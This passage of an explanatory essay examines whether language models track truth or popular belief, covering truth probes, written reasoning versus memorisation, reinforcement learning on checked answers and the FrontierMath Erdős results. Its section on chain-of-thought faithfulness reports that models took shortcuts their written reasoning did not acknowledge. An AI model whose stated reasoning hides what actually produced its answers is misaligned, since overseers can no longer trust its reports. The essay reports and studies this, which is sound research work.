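Popular myths could help distinguish truth from common belief, but not from what reliable sources write, because encyclopedias reject the myths too. That would take statements that reliable sources get wrong and the model has some way to check, such as a wrong product in a published multiplication table. If the probe marked the published product as false, it could not simply be reflecting what the source says. The number comparisons in Marks and Tegmark's data help partly, since probably few people have ever written that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. But a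 reliable writer would still give the correct answer if asked, so these comparisons can't distinguish truth from what reliable sources would say either.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the gap in accuracy between probes and the models' own answers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A more accurate probe might seem to show that the model contains correct information that its answers don't reflect. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J.

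| Questions | The model's answers | The probe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions with two options | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True and false claims by crowdworkers | 50.4% | 71.0% |

On the first two sets, the model and the probe rarely both had high confidence in conflicting answers. More often, one of them had low confidence. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration: its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. After GPT-2 XL was finetuned on correct answers, its own answers were more accurate than those of the original model's probe on two of the three sets.

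The third set did contain a significant number of cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, but also many where the probe was wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the results on that set considerably. So these models seldom represented a correct answer with confidence while giving a different one. This only partly matches the toy networks of Joshi and colleagues, which seemed to compute both a true and a false answer. Those networks had learned the rule behind each answer, whereas a real model may be unsure.

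### What written reasoning changes

Evans limited the voting account to answers a model gives immediately. When a model writes out its reasoning first, each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. If no source answers a question, the model can then split it into smaller questions that it can answer.

Counting letters is a simple example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive text as tokens, and this word may arrive as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, found the one D by spelling the word out, so it did not need a source that had already counted the letters.

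Models can do some reasoning without writing it down, but less reliably. For example, the small Llama model that Abreu and colleagues tested combined two facts far more reliably when it stated the intermediate fact first.

In larger models, it is hard to tell silent reasoning from memory. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes cutting off a model's written steps and making it answer at once, first on a published problem and then on a version with the same logic but different numbers. A model that can do the calculation silently should do about equally well on both. A model that does clearly better on the published problem has probably memorised the answer.

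*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) provides indirect evidence from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On older problems, a reasoning model was right 90.3% of the time when it finished its written reasoning and 6.6% of the time when it didn't. On the 30 problems from 2025, which came out after its training data ended, it got all 11 right where it finished its reasoning and none of the other 19.

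The paper attributes the 6.6% to memory, because these successes disappeared on the new problems. That evidence is weak, because a model that still had a 6.6% chance of solving each unfinished problem would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time. The large gap between finished and unfinished problems also doesn't prove that the writing produced the answers, since harder problems are less likely to be either finished or solved.

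### Whether the written steps determine the answer

Even a correct chain of reasoning may not cause the answer that follows it, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an answer that contradicted its own correct sum. A model may also have memorized the answer and written a solution that leads to it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives two examples of competition problems that a version of Gemini 2.0 Pro had memorised. It also reports that models took shortcuts their written reasoning did not acknowledge. Some of these shortcuts occurred on problems published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation can't explain them all. The written steps can therefore leave out part of what produced an answer, even on problems the model has not seen before.

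For difficult calculations, though, the model often can't reach the answer without the intermediate steps. But it can't calculate a fact such as a mountain's height, so if most sources misprint the height, a long chain of reasoning will probably start from the misprint. Reasoning helps most with misconceptions that conflict with other things the model has learned. A model might reject the claim that people use only 10% of their brains after recalling that damage to almost any part of the brain has some effect.

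### Training on checked answers

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. The model writes many attempts at each question, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, whether or not they match what people wrote.

Suppose 60% of the sources give a popular wrong answer to a question, 30% give the correct answer, and 10% give other wrong answers. The table shows what each kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly.

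| Training | What earns credit | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Matching the sources | 30% |
| Human ratings | Pleasing the raters | Depends on what the raters believe |
| Checked answers | Being correct | 100% |

Training a model with checked answers can correct a popular error even if everyone who wrote the training text believed it, provided the checker doesn't share the mistake. If people wrote the answer key and got an answer wrong, training will reinforce their error.

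The model also has to find the correct answer occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred attempts will usually include some correct answers. If the checker gives no credit for "I don't know", this training rewards guessing for the same reason that ordinary tests do. It could therefore reduce shared errors while making confident guesses more common.

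Answers to most questions about health, law or history can't be checked automatically. Habits that a model learns from mathematics, such as testing an answer before giving it, may also help with these subjects, but a better mathematics score doesn't show that they do.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Questions that no person has answered are the clearest cases where a model could not succeed by aggregating human answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 such questions, all based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for the most significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

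Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another by finding a counterexample. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total to five of the 68 problems. Computing for all attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run itself. Astra solved none of the remaining problems, despite two to five attempts at most of them.

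More solutions followed within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the test, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions appeared in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for any one model.

Astra could not have found its solutions by choosing the most common answer, because there were no existing answers to choose from, and Lean would have rejected an invalid proof no matter how popular it was. Astra could still have relied heavily on human work. Its training text includes a lot of mathematics, and Epoch AI also gave each model an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A new proof can largely combine known methods in a new way, much as Cunningham's computer could work out a rent that it could not have got from either source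 alone.

The low score also reflects the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean, as well as mathematical ability. A model had to translate its whole argument into Lean within the budget, including any earlier results it relied on that Lean's library lacks. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.
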